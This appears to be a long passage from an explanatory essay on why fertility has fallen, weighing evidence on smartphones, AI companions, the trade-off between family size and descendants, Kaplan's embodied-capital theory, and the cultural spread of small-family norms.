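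The covered counties were also richer and much more urban, so the raw gap can't all be due to phones. After adjusting for such differences in two ways, Myers and Hooper estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5% to 8% at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% at ages 20 to 24, with mostly smaller effects among older women. They attribute 33% to 52% of the national fall in the birth rate over those four years to the iPhone. In a check on the method, coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet sell the iPhone, made no difference to young women's births in 2008 and 2009. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that outside researchers found the results persuasive.

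The demographer Jenn Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, doubts that the iPhone caused the fall in births. AT&T built its network where customers were, and the housing crash of those years hit urban areas especially hard. One of the two adjustments depends so heavily on a few unusual counties that the comparison group is effectively 77 counties. The early phones also did very little, since Instagram appeared only in October 2010 and one of the top apps of 2008 was a virtual koi pond. Sarah Hayford, a sociologist quoted by McPhillips in *Smartphones arrived just before the US fertility rate plunged*, thinks wider access to IUDs and injectable contraceptives explains the fall in teenage births more directly.

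Myers and Hooper's own arithmetic gives a sense of how much each phone would have had to do. In 2011, about 14% of women and 15% of men aged 20 to 24 in covered counties owned an iPhone. If couples formed at random, at least one partner would have had one in 27% of them:

1 − (0.86 × 0.85) ≈ 0.27

Their higher estimate for that year is a 10% drop in births at those ages. To produce it, births to these couples would have had to fall by 37%. The lower estimate requires only 14%, which is easier to believe. (Friends' phones may also have kept people at home, in which case the effect per couple could be smaller.)

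Even if the effect is real, it may not come from people replacing sex with screens. Myers and Hooper cite national surveys in which the time teenagers spent with friends fell from 141 minutes a day in 2003 to 43 in 2024. Yet the share of girls and women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month stayed at about a quarter between 2002 and 2017–2019, while the share who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. The trends among people in their early thirties fit substitution better. In that age group, the share of women who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 65%, and the share of adults who had watched an X-rated film in the past year rose from 30% to 52% between 2000 and 2018. These are only trends, and many other things changed over the same years.

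In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) looked at 128 countries and found that teenage births typically began to fall faster once smartphones arrived. They argue that phones sped up an existing decline because, once enough teenagers socialise by phone, those who would rather meet in person have nobody to meet. They found no such change among women over 25 in the typical country, but they had first subtracted each country's overall birth trend, which would hide any effect phones had on women of all ages. Their second paper, *Wide and Shallow* (2026), proposes more broadly that digital contact encourages many shallow ties instead of the few deep ones that lead to lasting partnerships.

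Japan may offer a clearer case of people choosing something else over a family. In a 2021 survey of single people aged 25 to 34, cited by Yanagimoto (2026) in *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility*, about a quarter gave enjoying their hobbies as a reason for not marrying, though the most common reason was not having met the right person. Yanagimoto also finds that a first child reduces a mother's leisure by about 34 hours a week and a father's by about 7. His model of couples' choices includes better entertainment, women's wages and changing roles at home. It accounts for 73% of the recent fall in Japanese fertility, and better entertainment is the largest factor. However, the model represents better entertainment as a rise in how much people value free time, so it can't distinguish entertainment from anything else that made people value free time more.

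### AI companions

Surveys differ on how many people turn to chatbots for company. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these users, 31% (about 8% of all adults) consider their chatbot a friend, and 39% say it understands them better than most people do. This gives Byrnes some support, since a chatbot's approval doesn't raise anyone's rank. A Pew survey described in Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) asked specifically about emotional support and found that only 10% use chatbots for it.

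Some users of AI romantic companions are in committed relationships with people. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* describes a survey of young adults in such relationships. According to Deseret News (2026), the sample was 2,431 people aged 18 to 30, and those who also had an AI companion tended to have worse relationships with their human partners. The researchers can't tell whether the chatbots harmed the relationships or unhappy partners sought out chatbots, and a single survey can't show whether people with AI companions will go on to have fewer children.

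## Could having few children be a way to leave more descendants?

A couple who could afford a third child but stop at two may end up with just as many descendants, or more, if the money and attention they save allow their two children to raise larger families. Researchers in human behavioural ecology, which studies how people's behaviour affects their reproduction in different environments, have looked for this effect for decades. Like Turke and Betzig, they usually expect people to act in ways that increase their lifetime reproductive success. But Cully and Shenk (2024) point out in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography* that having as many births as possible is often a poor way to do that.

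### How many eggs a bird should lay

Birds face a quantity-quality trade-off too. In the 1940s David Lack, a British ornithologist, asked why birds often lay fewer eggs than they could. He answered that parents can bring only so much food to the nest. Beyond a certain number, an extra chick takes so much from the others that fewer survive in total.

Here is an invented human case. Suppose each child's chance of surviving is 1 minus 0.1 times the number of births in the family.

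| Births | Each child's chance of surviving | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |

If mothers of five end up with the most surviving children, and a mother of nine ends up with no more than a mother of one, selection would favour genes that lead to five births. Women who stopped at five would therefore not be neglecting their fitness.

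Birds seem to behave roughly as Lack expected. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) cites extensive research in which birds adjusted their clutch sizes to changing conditions in ways that tended to maximise their lifetime number of surviving young.

The evidence from people without modern medicine is less clear. Hillard Kaplan and Jane Lancaster review some of it in a chapter of the National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003). The !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, had births about 48 months apart, and one analysis found that this spacing left the most surviving children, though others have criticised it. Ache women in Paraguay waited longer between births than the calculated optimum. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used parish records to follow three generations in eighteenth- and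 nineteenth-century Finland and found evidence of the trade-off.

The results are mixed partly because strong, well-fed women tend to have both more births and healthier children. In the Gambia, women with more haemoglobin in their blood after a birth had their next child sooner, and more of their children survived. Many animals show the same pattern, but when experimenters change the number of young, which nobody can do with human families, the larger broods do worse. Kaplan, Hooper and colleagues note that child deaths can also cause births, because a mother who loses a baby has time and energy to invest in another.

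In a rich country, Lack's argument can hardly work through survival. If each birth lowers every child's chance of surviving by c, the best number of births is 1 ÷ 2c. With c at 0.1, as in the table, that is five. With c at 0.01, it is 50, more than three times the biological ceiling. So if small families leave more descendants today, it must be because children from small families have more children. For a couple with two children to have as many grandchildren as a couple with four, each of the two would need to have, on average, twice as many children as each of the four.

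### Rich people with small families

Wealth ought to ease the trade-off, since a rich couple can pay for both a good school and a fourth child. In many pre-industrial societies richer men did have more children, as men with wages did on Ifaluk. In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) argued that modern societies no longer fit this pattern, because he found that people with more wealth and success were having fewer children. He called this the central theoretical problem of sociobiology, whose basic assumption, as he put it, is that individuals exploit favourable environments to increase their share of the next generation.

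American women show a similar pattern by education. Among those who were 35 to 44 in 1990, high school dropouts had 2.77 children on average and women with graduate degrees had 1.43.

But the link between wealth and family size differs between men and women, and it depends on whether researchers count childless people. Suppose fathers average 2.2 children whether they are rich or poor, but 10% of rich men and 30% of poor men never become fathers. Researchers who studied only fathers would find no difference, but if they included all men, they would find that rich men average 29% more children than poor men (1.98 versus 1.54).

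Nettle and Pollet (2008) found this kind of pattern in British data. Men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poorer men were more likely to be childless. Women with higher personal incomes had fewer children, though this may be partly because many mothers cut their working hours. Nettle and Pollet also compared societies and found that wealth increased men's reproduction least in industrial countries and most in subsistence societies where many men had several wives. Even the weakest of these effects was as strong as the selection biologists usually measure in other species.

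Later Swedish evidence weakens Vining's claim further. The demographer Martin Kolk added up what people born between 1940 and 1970 earned over most of their working lives. Men with higher total incomes had more children in every cohort. Women with higher total incomes had fewer children in the oldest cohorts but more in the youngest.

So it is no longer true in general that the rich have fewer children. But a weaker version of the problem remains, because wealth leads to surprisingly few extra births. A surgeon who earns five times as much as a porter could feed and house five times as many children, but he probably has at most one more. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* describes a similar contrast in poorer countries. Where wealth takes the form of food, richer people have often had markedly more surviving children, but in communities that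 depend more on markets, many studies find no effect or a negative one.

The economist Jason Collins distinguishes the trade-off between the number of children and their social position from the trade-off between the number of children and the number of later descendants. Writers on this subject often treat the two as one. In *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, he argues that if investing in children raises fitness as well as status, it must at some point lead to more children. Researchers can look for that increase in records of grandchildren.

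### Counting grandchildren in Albuquerque

Kaplan and his colleagues tested Lack's argument with the Albuquerque interviews they also used to compare fathers with stepfathers. They interviewed 7,107 men, 1,325 of them at greater length. If the argument applied to these men, those with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren, and ideally that number would be close to two, the most common family size.

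Kaplan and colleagues reported in 1995 that the men with the most children, more than twelve, also had the most grandchildren. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they didn't have more children of their own. A later study by Ulrich Mueller found much the same, using data that included American military personnel and German doctors.

Few men have more than twelve children, so estimates for the largest families are uncertain. The samples were also unusual, and counting grandchildren would miss any benefit that appeared only in later generations. A family might need two or three generations to turn a good education into property and then use that property to support large families.

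### Four generations in Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using data on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They found out how many children each person's parents had and what the head of the household did for a living. They then used national registers to trace the cohort's descendants to the end of 2009, by which time some were great-great-grandchildren.

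Small families did help children to get ahead. People from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantage was largest for children whose parents already had a high socioeconomic position. One explanation Goodman and colleagues discuss is that the welfare state pays for every child's basic schooling, while only well-off parents can buy private tuition, which they have to divide among their children. Much of the advantage persisted in the cohort's children and grandchildren.

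None of this led to more descendants. The researchers estimated each person's fitness by working out how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing number of children, then multiplying by relatedness and adding up the results. For example, a granddaughter who could expect 1.2 more children would add ¼ × 1.2 = 0.3 to her grandparent's total. People from families of seven or more had slightly higher fitness (by 0.12 standard deviations) than people from families of one or two, even though more of them died young. Seven children who each leave at least as many descendants as a child from a family of two give their parents at least three and a half times as many descendants as the parents of two have.

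Goodman and colleagues also compared the cohort members with one another and found that fitness rose almost linearly with their number of children, whether their own parents had been rich or poor. Unlike in the table of births and survivors, fitness didn't peak at a moderate family size. It didn't level off among the largest families either. The average person in the cohort had 1.7 children, far fewer than would have produced the most descendants.

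The number of children a person had also correlated strongly with their long-term fitness (0.84), and the number of grandchildren correlated even more strongly (0.97). So in a country like Sweden, having fewer children usually means having lower long-term fitness.

Someone defending low fertility could argue that, as with the strong, well-fed mothers, couples with better health or more helpful relatives had larger families, and every Swedish couple had the number of children that was best in its own circumstances. Larger families would then have more grandchildren, even though a third child would have meant fewer grandchildren for the couples who stopped at two. The records can't rule this out, because nobody assigned family sizes at random. But for a third child to reduce the number of grandchildren, the three children would have to average less than two thirds as many children each as the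 two would have had. Neither the Uppsala data nor the Albuquerque data show any sign of an effect that large.

By 2009, cohort members from high-status families had fewer great-grandchildren than those from low-status families who had the same number of children, because their lines reproduced later. The high-status members had their first child at 27.2 on average, compared with 25.8 for the low-status members, and the delay built up over the generations. The two groups had about the same number of grandchildren, but the high-status group's great-grandchildren were arriving later. Reproducing early increases a line's share of a growing population, but Goodman and colleagues note that when fertility is below replacement, having the same number of children sooner may only bring a line to extinction faster.

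The cohort came from one region of a country with an unusually strong welfare state. In a harsher economy, an extra sibling might harm a child's prospects more. But having the extra child would lower the parents' fitness only if it left them with fewer grandchildren, and studies in other rich countries over shorter periods haven't found that either.

### Small families as insurance against catastrophe

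James Boone and Karen Kessler offered a different defence in *More status or more children?* (1999). Families with wealth and influence are more likely to survive famines, epidemics and wars. A lineage with high status and few children may grow slowly in ordinary times but still end up with more descendants, because a disaster destroys most of its faster-growing rivals. The logic is sound, since the size of a lineage multiplies from one generation to the next and heavy losses in one generation can cancel several generations of growth.

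The high-status lineage needs a larger survival advantage if it gives up more children or if disasters are rarer. If the rival lineage has a fraction g more children per generation and a disaster strikes every k generations, the high-status lineage breaks even when its members are (1 + g)^k times as likely to survive each disaster.

| Rival's extra children per generation | Disaster every 3 generations | Every 5 generations | Every 10 generations |
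|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times as likely | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 2.0 times | 3.1 times | 9.3 times |
| 50% | 3.4 times | 7.6 times | 58 times |

In an age when famine or plague struck every century or so, a lord who gave up a tenth of his possible descendants to keep an estate together could well have left more descendants in the long run. The argument is much weaker for a couple today who have two children when they could have three. If disasters come every ten generations, or about 300 years, the couple's high-status lineage would end up larger only if fewer than 2% of the rival three-child lineage survived each disaster, even if everyone in the high-status lineage survived.

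Status would also have to last until the disaster came. In Uppsala, the size of the parents' family explained 2.0% of the differences in education among the cohort, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren. The parents' social position explained more, but its share also fell, from 11.2% to 1.6%. A couple who have a small family in 2026 can't expect it to protect their descendants much in 2200.

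*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* lists Boone and Kessler's paper among several early theoretical attempts to explain low fertility that didn't examine people's actual behaviour. The Swedish data don't test Boone and Kessler's central claim directly, because Sweden had no famine or invasion during the period the records cover. Even if the claim is right about the past, it may explain only why people want status. A desire that protected families during plagues can still leave them with fewer descendants when there are no plagues.

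Noble families in fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Portugal, whom Boone had studied earlier, show how hard it can be to tell whether favouring a few children helps a family line survive or leaves it with fewer descendants. Wealthy parents raised as many children as they could but gave most of the property to a few. Many of the others became priests or nuns, and some families kept them in reserve in monasteries and convents in case an heir died without children. This protected the estate, which may have helped the line survive. Kaplan and Lancaster suspect that it already left the parents with fewer descendants, and that people began to depart from maximising fitness as soon as there was property to inherit.

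### Kaplan's theory of embodied capital

Kaplan himself attributes low fertility to motives that used to raise fitness. His theory begins with how foragers acquire "embodied capital", his term for the strength, skill and knowledge that people build up in their bodies and brains.

Forager children eat more than they produce until they are between 15 and 22, depending on the group. Hunting is so difficult that people keep improving at it for about two decades. Parents therefore had to judge how long to feed a child who was still learning, and whether to send it to pick fruit now or let it practise something that would bring in more food later. Kaplan and colleagues think selection made people sensitive to these returns. Where skill brought in much more food, parents invested more in each child.

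Nearly all of foragers' wealth was food, and a well-nourished woman who isn't doing exhausting work conceives more easily. A family that was good at producing food would therefore have more children without anybody aiming at a particular number. Foragers needed to want food and capable children, but they had little use for a separate desire to have as many descendants as possible.

That link broke when people began to hold wealth in land, cattle and money. A woman with a million dollars in the bank is no more fertile than one with ten thousand. Extra money leads to more children only if people decide to have them, and as far as Kaplan can tell, humans never evolved a strong desire to have more children whenever they have money to spare.

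Modern economies then raised the returns to skill. American men with a graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men who had only been to elementary school in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much by 1990. Child mortality had also fallen, so money spent on a child's education was much less likely to be lost. Each birth also became a larger commitment, because nearly every baby would live to need all those years of support. Parents responded as their ancestors would have, by investing more in each child.

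The number of children a couple can afford is what they are willing to spend on children divided by what they think each child needs. If they have $400,000 to spend and think each child needs $100,000, they can have four. If they decide each child needs $200,000, they can have two. A couple with twice the money who think each child needs $400,000 will also stop at two, which is the theory's answer to Vining's problem. Educated parents tend to get more out of spending on schooling because they teach their children more at home, which schooling can build on, so they have reason to spend more per child.

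In focus groups in Albuquerque in 1991, many men said that the time and money needed to raise a child were the main limit on their family size. Several Hispanic men from large families remembered siblings sharing a bedroom, but said that each child now needs their own. Children don't need separate bedrooms to survive and have children themselves. Kaplan and Lancaster admit that they know very little about how such standards arise.

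The theory also explains why people have fewer children than they want. Men and women who invest in their own skills spend longer in education, and they choose a partner more carefully because they expect to invest heavily in raising children together. Some wait too long to have as many children as they wanted. Kaplan and colleagues attribute fertility below replacement mainly to this delay among the most educated, and less to a wish for fewer than two children.

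The Uppsala results fit the theory well, since small families brought status but no extra descendants. The researchers who proposed the theory don't regard their own American data as a definitive test, partly because they ran some of the analyses before they formed the hypotheses.

*Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, a paper from November 2025, raises a more serious difficulty for Kaplan's explanation. Countries with more education, higher incomes and lower mortality tend to have lower fertility, as he would expect. But over the past 60 years, the countries where these conditions improved most were only slightly more likely to have the largest falls in fertility. The paper attributes much of the variation to marriage and inheritance customs and to the spread of cultural norms. Rising returns to education may explain why parents everywhere come to want smaller families,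 but they don't predict well when or how fast this change happens.

### Rival explanations in Bangladesh

The anthropologist Mary Shenk and her colleagues compared three explanations for the rapid fall in fertility in rural Bangladesh. They had records going back to 1966 on about 250,000 people and detailed interviews with nearly 800 women. According to Medical News Today, they sorted 64 factors related to family size under the three explanations. In the first, parents have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive. In the second, parents have fewer children because, as a market economy develops, children become more expensive and education pays better. In the third, people pick up the idea of a small family from others.

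The researchers then compared how well statistical models based on each explanation accounted for the number of children women had. This is more informative than testing one theory alone, because schooling, falling mortality and new ideas usually arrive together, and each will look important if the others are ignored. *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013) reports that the economic models did best. They did so for both births and surviving children, though Shenk and colleagues thought that all three processes probably contributed and reinforced one another.

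This is good evidence that parents respond to the costs and returns of investing in children, but it can't show what they hope to gain. A mother might pay school fees so that her son will have a respected job or so that he will give her many grandchildren, and either motive would fit the economic model. The economic models may also have had some advantage because a household's income is easier to measure than the influence of a neighbour's opinions.

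### Adaptation or misfire?

Limiting births was probably good for fitness in some past environments, particularly where an extra baby put its siblings' lives at risk. In rich countries today it almost certainly isn't. Several theorists have built models in which it could be, but where researchers have counted, people with more children have had more descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) classifies Kaplan's theory among those in which low fertility is not adaptive, and Kaplan agrees.

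Having few children is a different kind of misfire from a beetle mating with a bottle. The beetle gets nothing from it, whereas parents who stop at two and pay for university usually get what they wanted, a child with better prospects. They are still investing heavily in people who carry their genes, and they adjust the investment sensibly when its returns change. But those returns now come as salaries and social standing, which used to lead to more surviving children and now mostly don't.

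This makes it easier to tell whether parents want capable children or many descendants. Among foragers, the two went together. In twentieth-century Sweden, most parents had small families, whose children did well but left fewer descendants. Some of these parents presumably believed that they were also doing the best for their family line. But if somebody had told them that four children with worse school marks would leave twice as many great-grandchildren, probably few would have changed their plans.

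## Has culture led people to act against their genetic interests?

Kaplan's theory explains small families by what each couple gains from investing more in each child. But couples also pick up ideas about family size from other people, and a habit can spread even if everyone who adopts it leaves fewer descendants. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, made this argument in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) and developed it in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005). They think such spread explains at least part of the fall in birth rates.

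### Learning from people other than parents

People get their genes only from their parents, but they learn habits from teachers, employers, friends and strangers on television. If children learned only from their parents, a habit of having small families would spread no better than a gene with the same effect, because people with the habit would have fewer children to teach.

Copying successful people usually makes sense. A young hunter who can't tell why the best hunter in camp brings home so much meat can copy his arrows, routes and hours, and will probably improve. He may also copy things that don't help, such as the man's haircut. In Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Hanson quotes an experiment from *Not by Genes Alone* in which people tended to voice opinions on student activism similar to those of an expert they had just heard. An expert on the Ming dynasty influenced them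 as much as an expert on activism.

Richerson and Boyd apply this to careers. Modern economies need managers, politicians and other professionals, and competition for these jobs is fierce. People who put off marriage and children to study and work have an advantage, so the winners tend to have small families. Other people notice and imitate these professionals. A childless headteacher has no genetic descendants but may influence thousands of pupils. Those who copy her devotion to work will tend to have fewer children, even if she never recommends childlessness.

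### A minimal model

Suppose that people with a small-family habit have a fraction c fewer children than everyone else, who exactly replace themselves. The children grow up with their parents' habit, and each person with the habit then wins over s other people on average. While the habit is rare, it spreads if

(1 − c) × (1 + s) > 1

If the habit reduces people's offspring by a fifth, 100 people with the habit leave only 80 in the next generation. If those 80 convert 20 others, or one for every four of them, s is 0.25 and the number returns to 100. With more converts, the habit spreads.

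| Offspring given up | Converts each person must win for the habit to spread |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 0.11 |
| 20% | more than 0.25 |
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 75% | more than 3 |

(The formula leaves out converts won by people who have no children at all. A monastery can last for centuries if each monk recruits one successor.)

At these rates a habit barely spreads, and real birth rates fell much faster. If a habit halves family size, each person with it must win about 3.3 converts for it to grow from 1% to 10% of a population in three generations. Parents rarely have that much influence outside their own families, but a teacher or a television writer easily could.

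The habit of having fewer children can spread without any genetic change. Each person who adopts it has fewer children than she otherwise would have had, which lowers her fitness relative to people who don't adopt it. But if people of every genetic background adopt it at the same rate, it can halve a country's birth rate without changing how common any gene variant is.

Colleran's review, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, describes more detailed models. In one, parents pass on only a liking for education, but schooling exposes their children to teachers with small families, so the small-family norm spreads with schooling. In another, a preference for contraception spreads despite strong natural selection against it if people learn a lot from their peers and don't conform too closely to the existing norm.

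Colleran points out that these models usually assume that high-status people have fewer children, without explaining why they do. The assumption also doesn't fit Sweden, where Kolk found that richer men had more children, so copying them would raise the birth rate.

### Fewer relatives, less encouragement

*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) proposes a different reason for small-family norms to spread. Relatives, unlike friends and colleagues, have a genetic interest in each other's children, so they may encourage one another slightly more to have them. In a village full of cousins, this would maintain a norm of large families. When people move away for school and work, they talk mostly to non-relatives, and the encouragement weakens.

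Even a small difference between relatives and others in any one conversation could lower fertility over time, because its effects accumulate. If each generation passed on an ideal family size 10% smaller than the one it had learned, an ideal of six children would fall to about three after six generations. But Brazil's fertility fell from 6.3 to 2.3 children per woman in forty years, so the norm there would have had to shift many times within a single generation.

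Newson and colleagues tested whether relatives give different advice than friends do. They had 379 women, mostly British, read a story in which a childless woman called Nicola asks either her mother or an older friend whether to have a baby. The participants wrote the mother's or friend's reply and then gave their own opinion. When Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, women who had written as her mother had about a quarter of the odds of thinking she should get pregnant, compared with women who had written as her friend. When Nicola was well placed to raise a child, women who had written as her mother had about twice the odds, although that difference could be due to chance.

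This is weak support for the hypothesis. A mother who cares about her daughter's happiness would worry about her daughter raising a child alone, even if the mother didn't want grandchildren. More importantly, the role affected the women's private opinions but had no reliable effect on the replies they wrote. The replies are the better test because norms spread through what people tell each other.

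Paul Turke had already linked small families to the loss of relatives, arguing that people limit their families when they have no grandmothers and aunts nearby to help with the children. If he is right, a couple who move to a city and hire a good nanny should want more children than similar couples without one. Newson and colleagues' explanation predicts that the nanny should matter less than regular contact with relatives, even by phone.

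*Why Do People Become Modern* (Newson and Richerson, 2009) extends the hypothesis to modernisation in general. Newson and Richerson observe that norms encouraging people to pursue genetic fitness are still weakening, even in countries that industrialised several generations ago.

### How small families spread across Europe

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers at Princeton University collected birth records from hundreds of European regions. Ansley Coale, Susan Watkins and their colleagues concluded in the project's main 1986 volume that the habit of limiting births within marriage had spread from France, mostly along cultural and linguistic lines. Some of the best evidence comes from Belgium, where the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with neighbouring Dutch-speaking villages in similar economic conditions. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village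 in 62 of the pairs, compared with the 35 or so we would expect if language had made no difference. On average, it fell there about 20 years earlier.

Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*, give similar comparisons between cities:

| City and main regional language | Literacy in 1880 | Start of the fall in marital fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Liège (French) | 59% | 1875 |
| Bruges (Dutch) | 61% | 1905 |
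| Barcelona (Catalan) | 43% | 1865 |
| Bilbao (Basque) | 46% | 1925 |

Catalan is closely related to French, but Basque is unrelated. France itself had a similar divide. Most French couples were limiting the size of their families before 1830, but in Finistère, a part of Brittany where people traditionally spoke Breton, births within marriage didn't fall by 10% until 1905.

Spolaore and Wacziarg tested the pattern across 771 regions. For the languages people spoke in each region in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, they measured distance from French by counting branches on the family tree of languages. To separate culture from economics, they adjusted for infant mortality, literacy, urbanisation, population density and distance from coalfields, although they had some of these figures for only part of the sample. People in regions with languages closer to French still limited their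 families earlier. Spolaore and Wacziarg also compared distance from French with distance from English. England led the Industrial Revolution, so if industry had been the main cause, regions culturally close to England should have changed first. According to their 2017 slides for *Fertility and Modernity*, distance from French was the better predictor.

But language is only a rough measure of culture. Neighbours who share a language also trade with and work for each other and live under similar laws, so some economic differences may remain even between matched villages. Critics of the Princeton project also argue that a few couples in each region may have been limiting births long before the regional average fell by 10%, so the spread may have been more gradual than it looks.

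Spolaore and Wacziarg don't reject economic explanations. In their model, a couple choose the number of children, f, that gives the highest value of

bf − ½kf² − σ(n − f)

Here b is the benefit of each child, k determines how quickly the burden grows, and n is the number of children the couple would have without birth control. σ is the penalty for each birth they avoid, which could be the trouble of contraception or the disapproval of their neighbours. The best number of children for them is (b + σ) ÷ k, up to a maximum of n.

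A hypothetical couple with k = 1, n = 7, σ = 5 and b = 3 would have seven children, because the formula gives eight and the maximum is seven. If children become less useful and b falls to 2, the formula gives seven, so the couple still has seven. If the disapproval then disappears, σ falls to zero and they have two. Economic pressure to have fewer children can therefore grow for decades without affecting family size until norms change. The economics still matters, because if b had stayed at 3, the couple would have had three children after the disapproval disappeared.

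A British trial gives some evidence that norms can change quickly. In 1877 the authorities prosecuted Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh for selling a cheap handbook on contraception. The public argued mostly about whether couples had any right to choose the size of their families, and much less about particular methods. According to Spolaore and Wacziarg, Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that fertility fell after the trial in English-speaking places with very different economies.

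### Soap operas in Brazil

Television allows a cleaner test than language, because researchers know when each place got its signal. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studied Rede Globo, a network with a near monopoly on Brazilian soap operas. The families in its programmes were much smaller than those of its viewers. In 115 of the programmes, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had only one.

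Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the published estimate that living in an area with the TV signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect.

Several results in the working paper *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) make it less likely that Globo simply expanded first into places that were modernising anyway. Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours. Births didn't begin to fall until the year Globo arrived, and a signal in a neighbouring area had no effect. A rival network that showed mostly Mexican and American programmes didn't reduce births either, so the content seems to have mattered, not just having a television.

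Viewers paid attention to the characters. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the twenty most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's soap operas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. The effect on births was larger for women close in age to the leading female characters and after programmes about people rising in society. These characters are an extreme example of Boyd and Richerson's argument, because fictional women can influence millions of people despite having no genes.

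But the effect was small. Conversable Economist reports that television accounted for about 7% of the fall in Brazilian fertility. Fertility fell from 5.8 to 2.9 children per woman between 1970 and 1991, so television's share was about 0.2 children per woman. The study shows that media can lower birth rates without a matching change in local economic conditions, but most of the decline had other causes.

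### Educated neighbours in rural Poland

In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) examined whether neighbours influence how many children women have. They interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and a town in a farming area of Poland, all within about 30 square kilometres. The women shared a religion and ethnicity, and their communities had similar economies. Those over 45 had 3.8 children on average, far above the national figure.

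Educated women had fewer children, as they do in most places. A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had 13% fewer. But living in a community whose average education was one standard deviation higher reduced a woman's fertility by 18%, regardless of her own education. The model predicted 3.25 children per woman in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated one.

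Colleran and colleagues adjusted for household wealth, farming and involvement in the market economy, both for each woman and for her community. They also tested the economic view, which predicts that if small families were a response to competition over children's education, highly educated women would react most strongly to having educated neighbours. Highly educated women did not react most strongly, and less educated women also had fewer children when they lived in more educated communities. Their friends there were also more educated, and the women may have picked up the idea of a smaller family from them.

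The study can't rule out other explanations. Women who wanted few children may have chosen to live in the more educated villages, or those villages may have had better jobs that the survey missed. The findings also count against part of Newson and colleagues' hypothesis, because women in the more educated communities had about the same proportion of relatives among their close contacts as other women did. If educated neighbours lower fertility, they must do so in some way other than by reducing that proportion.

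### Does economic change come first?

The best evidence for economic explanations of low fertility is still the comparison of models in rural Bangladesh by Shenk, Towner and Kress (2013), *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models*. *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics* reports that women there who moved to cities and earned more had fewer children. But these women also had more schooling and would have met new people in the city, so higher earnings may not be the reason.

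Boyd and Richerson's own account also needs some economic change. Without well-paid professional jobs, nobody would gain status by delaying children to compete for them. Culture may then explain why small families spread to people without such jobs or any prospect of one. French couples limited their families before France had much industry, so industry doesn't always come first. But economics had a role there too. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite work by David de la Croix and Faustine Perrin in which a simple model of costs and benefits explains 38% of the variation in nineteenth-century French fertility.

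In an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde now ranks changed social norms, probably spread by phones and social media, above service jobs, competition in education and the cost of housing as a cause of low fertility. In 2001 his economic reasoning would have led him to expect a fertility rate of 1.7 or 1.8 in Colombia by 2026, but the actual rate is about 1.1. Thompson also cites a Chinese survey in which the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. Neither genes nor the cost of raising a child can have changed enough in eleven years to explain such a large rise, though changes in the survey or in what people felt free to admit might account for some of it.

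Culture can also promote large families. Newson and colleagues cite interviews in Africa in which most people found it "fearful" to die without children. In some traditional beliefs, a person with no son to perform the burial rites became an unhappy wandering ghost. The Amish and the Hutterites have kept large families in rich North America, and Richerson and Boyd credit customs that limit outsiders' influence. So culture can raise or lower fertility, depending on whom people learn from and how many children those people have.

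### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson argues that low fertility is a symptom of a more general failure of cultural evolution. In the Nothing Human interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he calls cultural evolution "humanity's superpower" and says "we broke it".

Hanson argues that the world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Those with harmful customs tended to shrink, starve or lose wars, and others replaced them. Over the last few centuries, these cultures merged into a few hundred national ones and then, at least among elites, into a single world culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die, and activists change customs quickly for reasons unrelated to survival. Because variety is low and selection is weak, Hanson expects customs to drift in harmful directions with nothing to correct them. On Overcoming Bias, he writes that differences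 in fertility are the main remaining selection pressure and take centuries to have an effect. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* adds the premise that selection between whole cultures matters more than selection among customs inside one culture. The argument needs this premise because customs still compete as much as ever inside the world culture.

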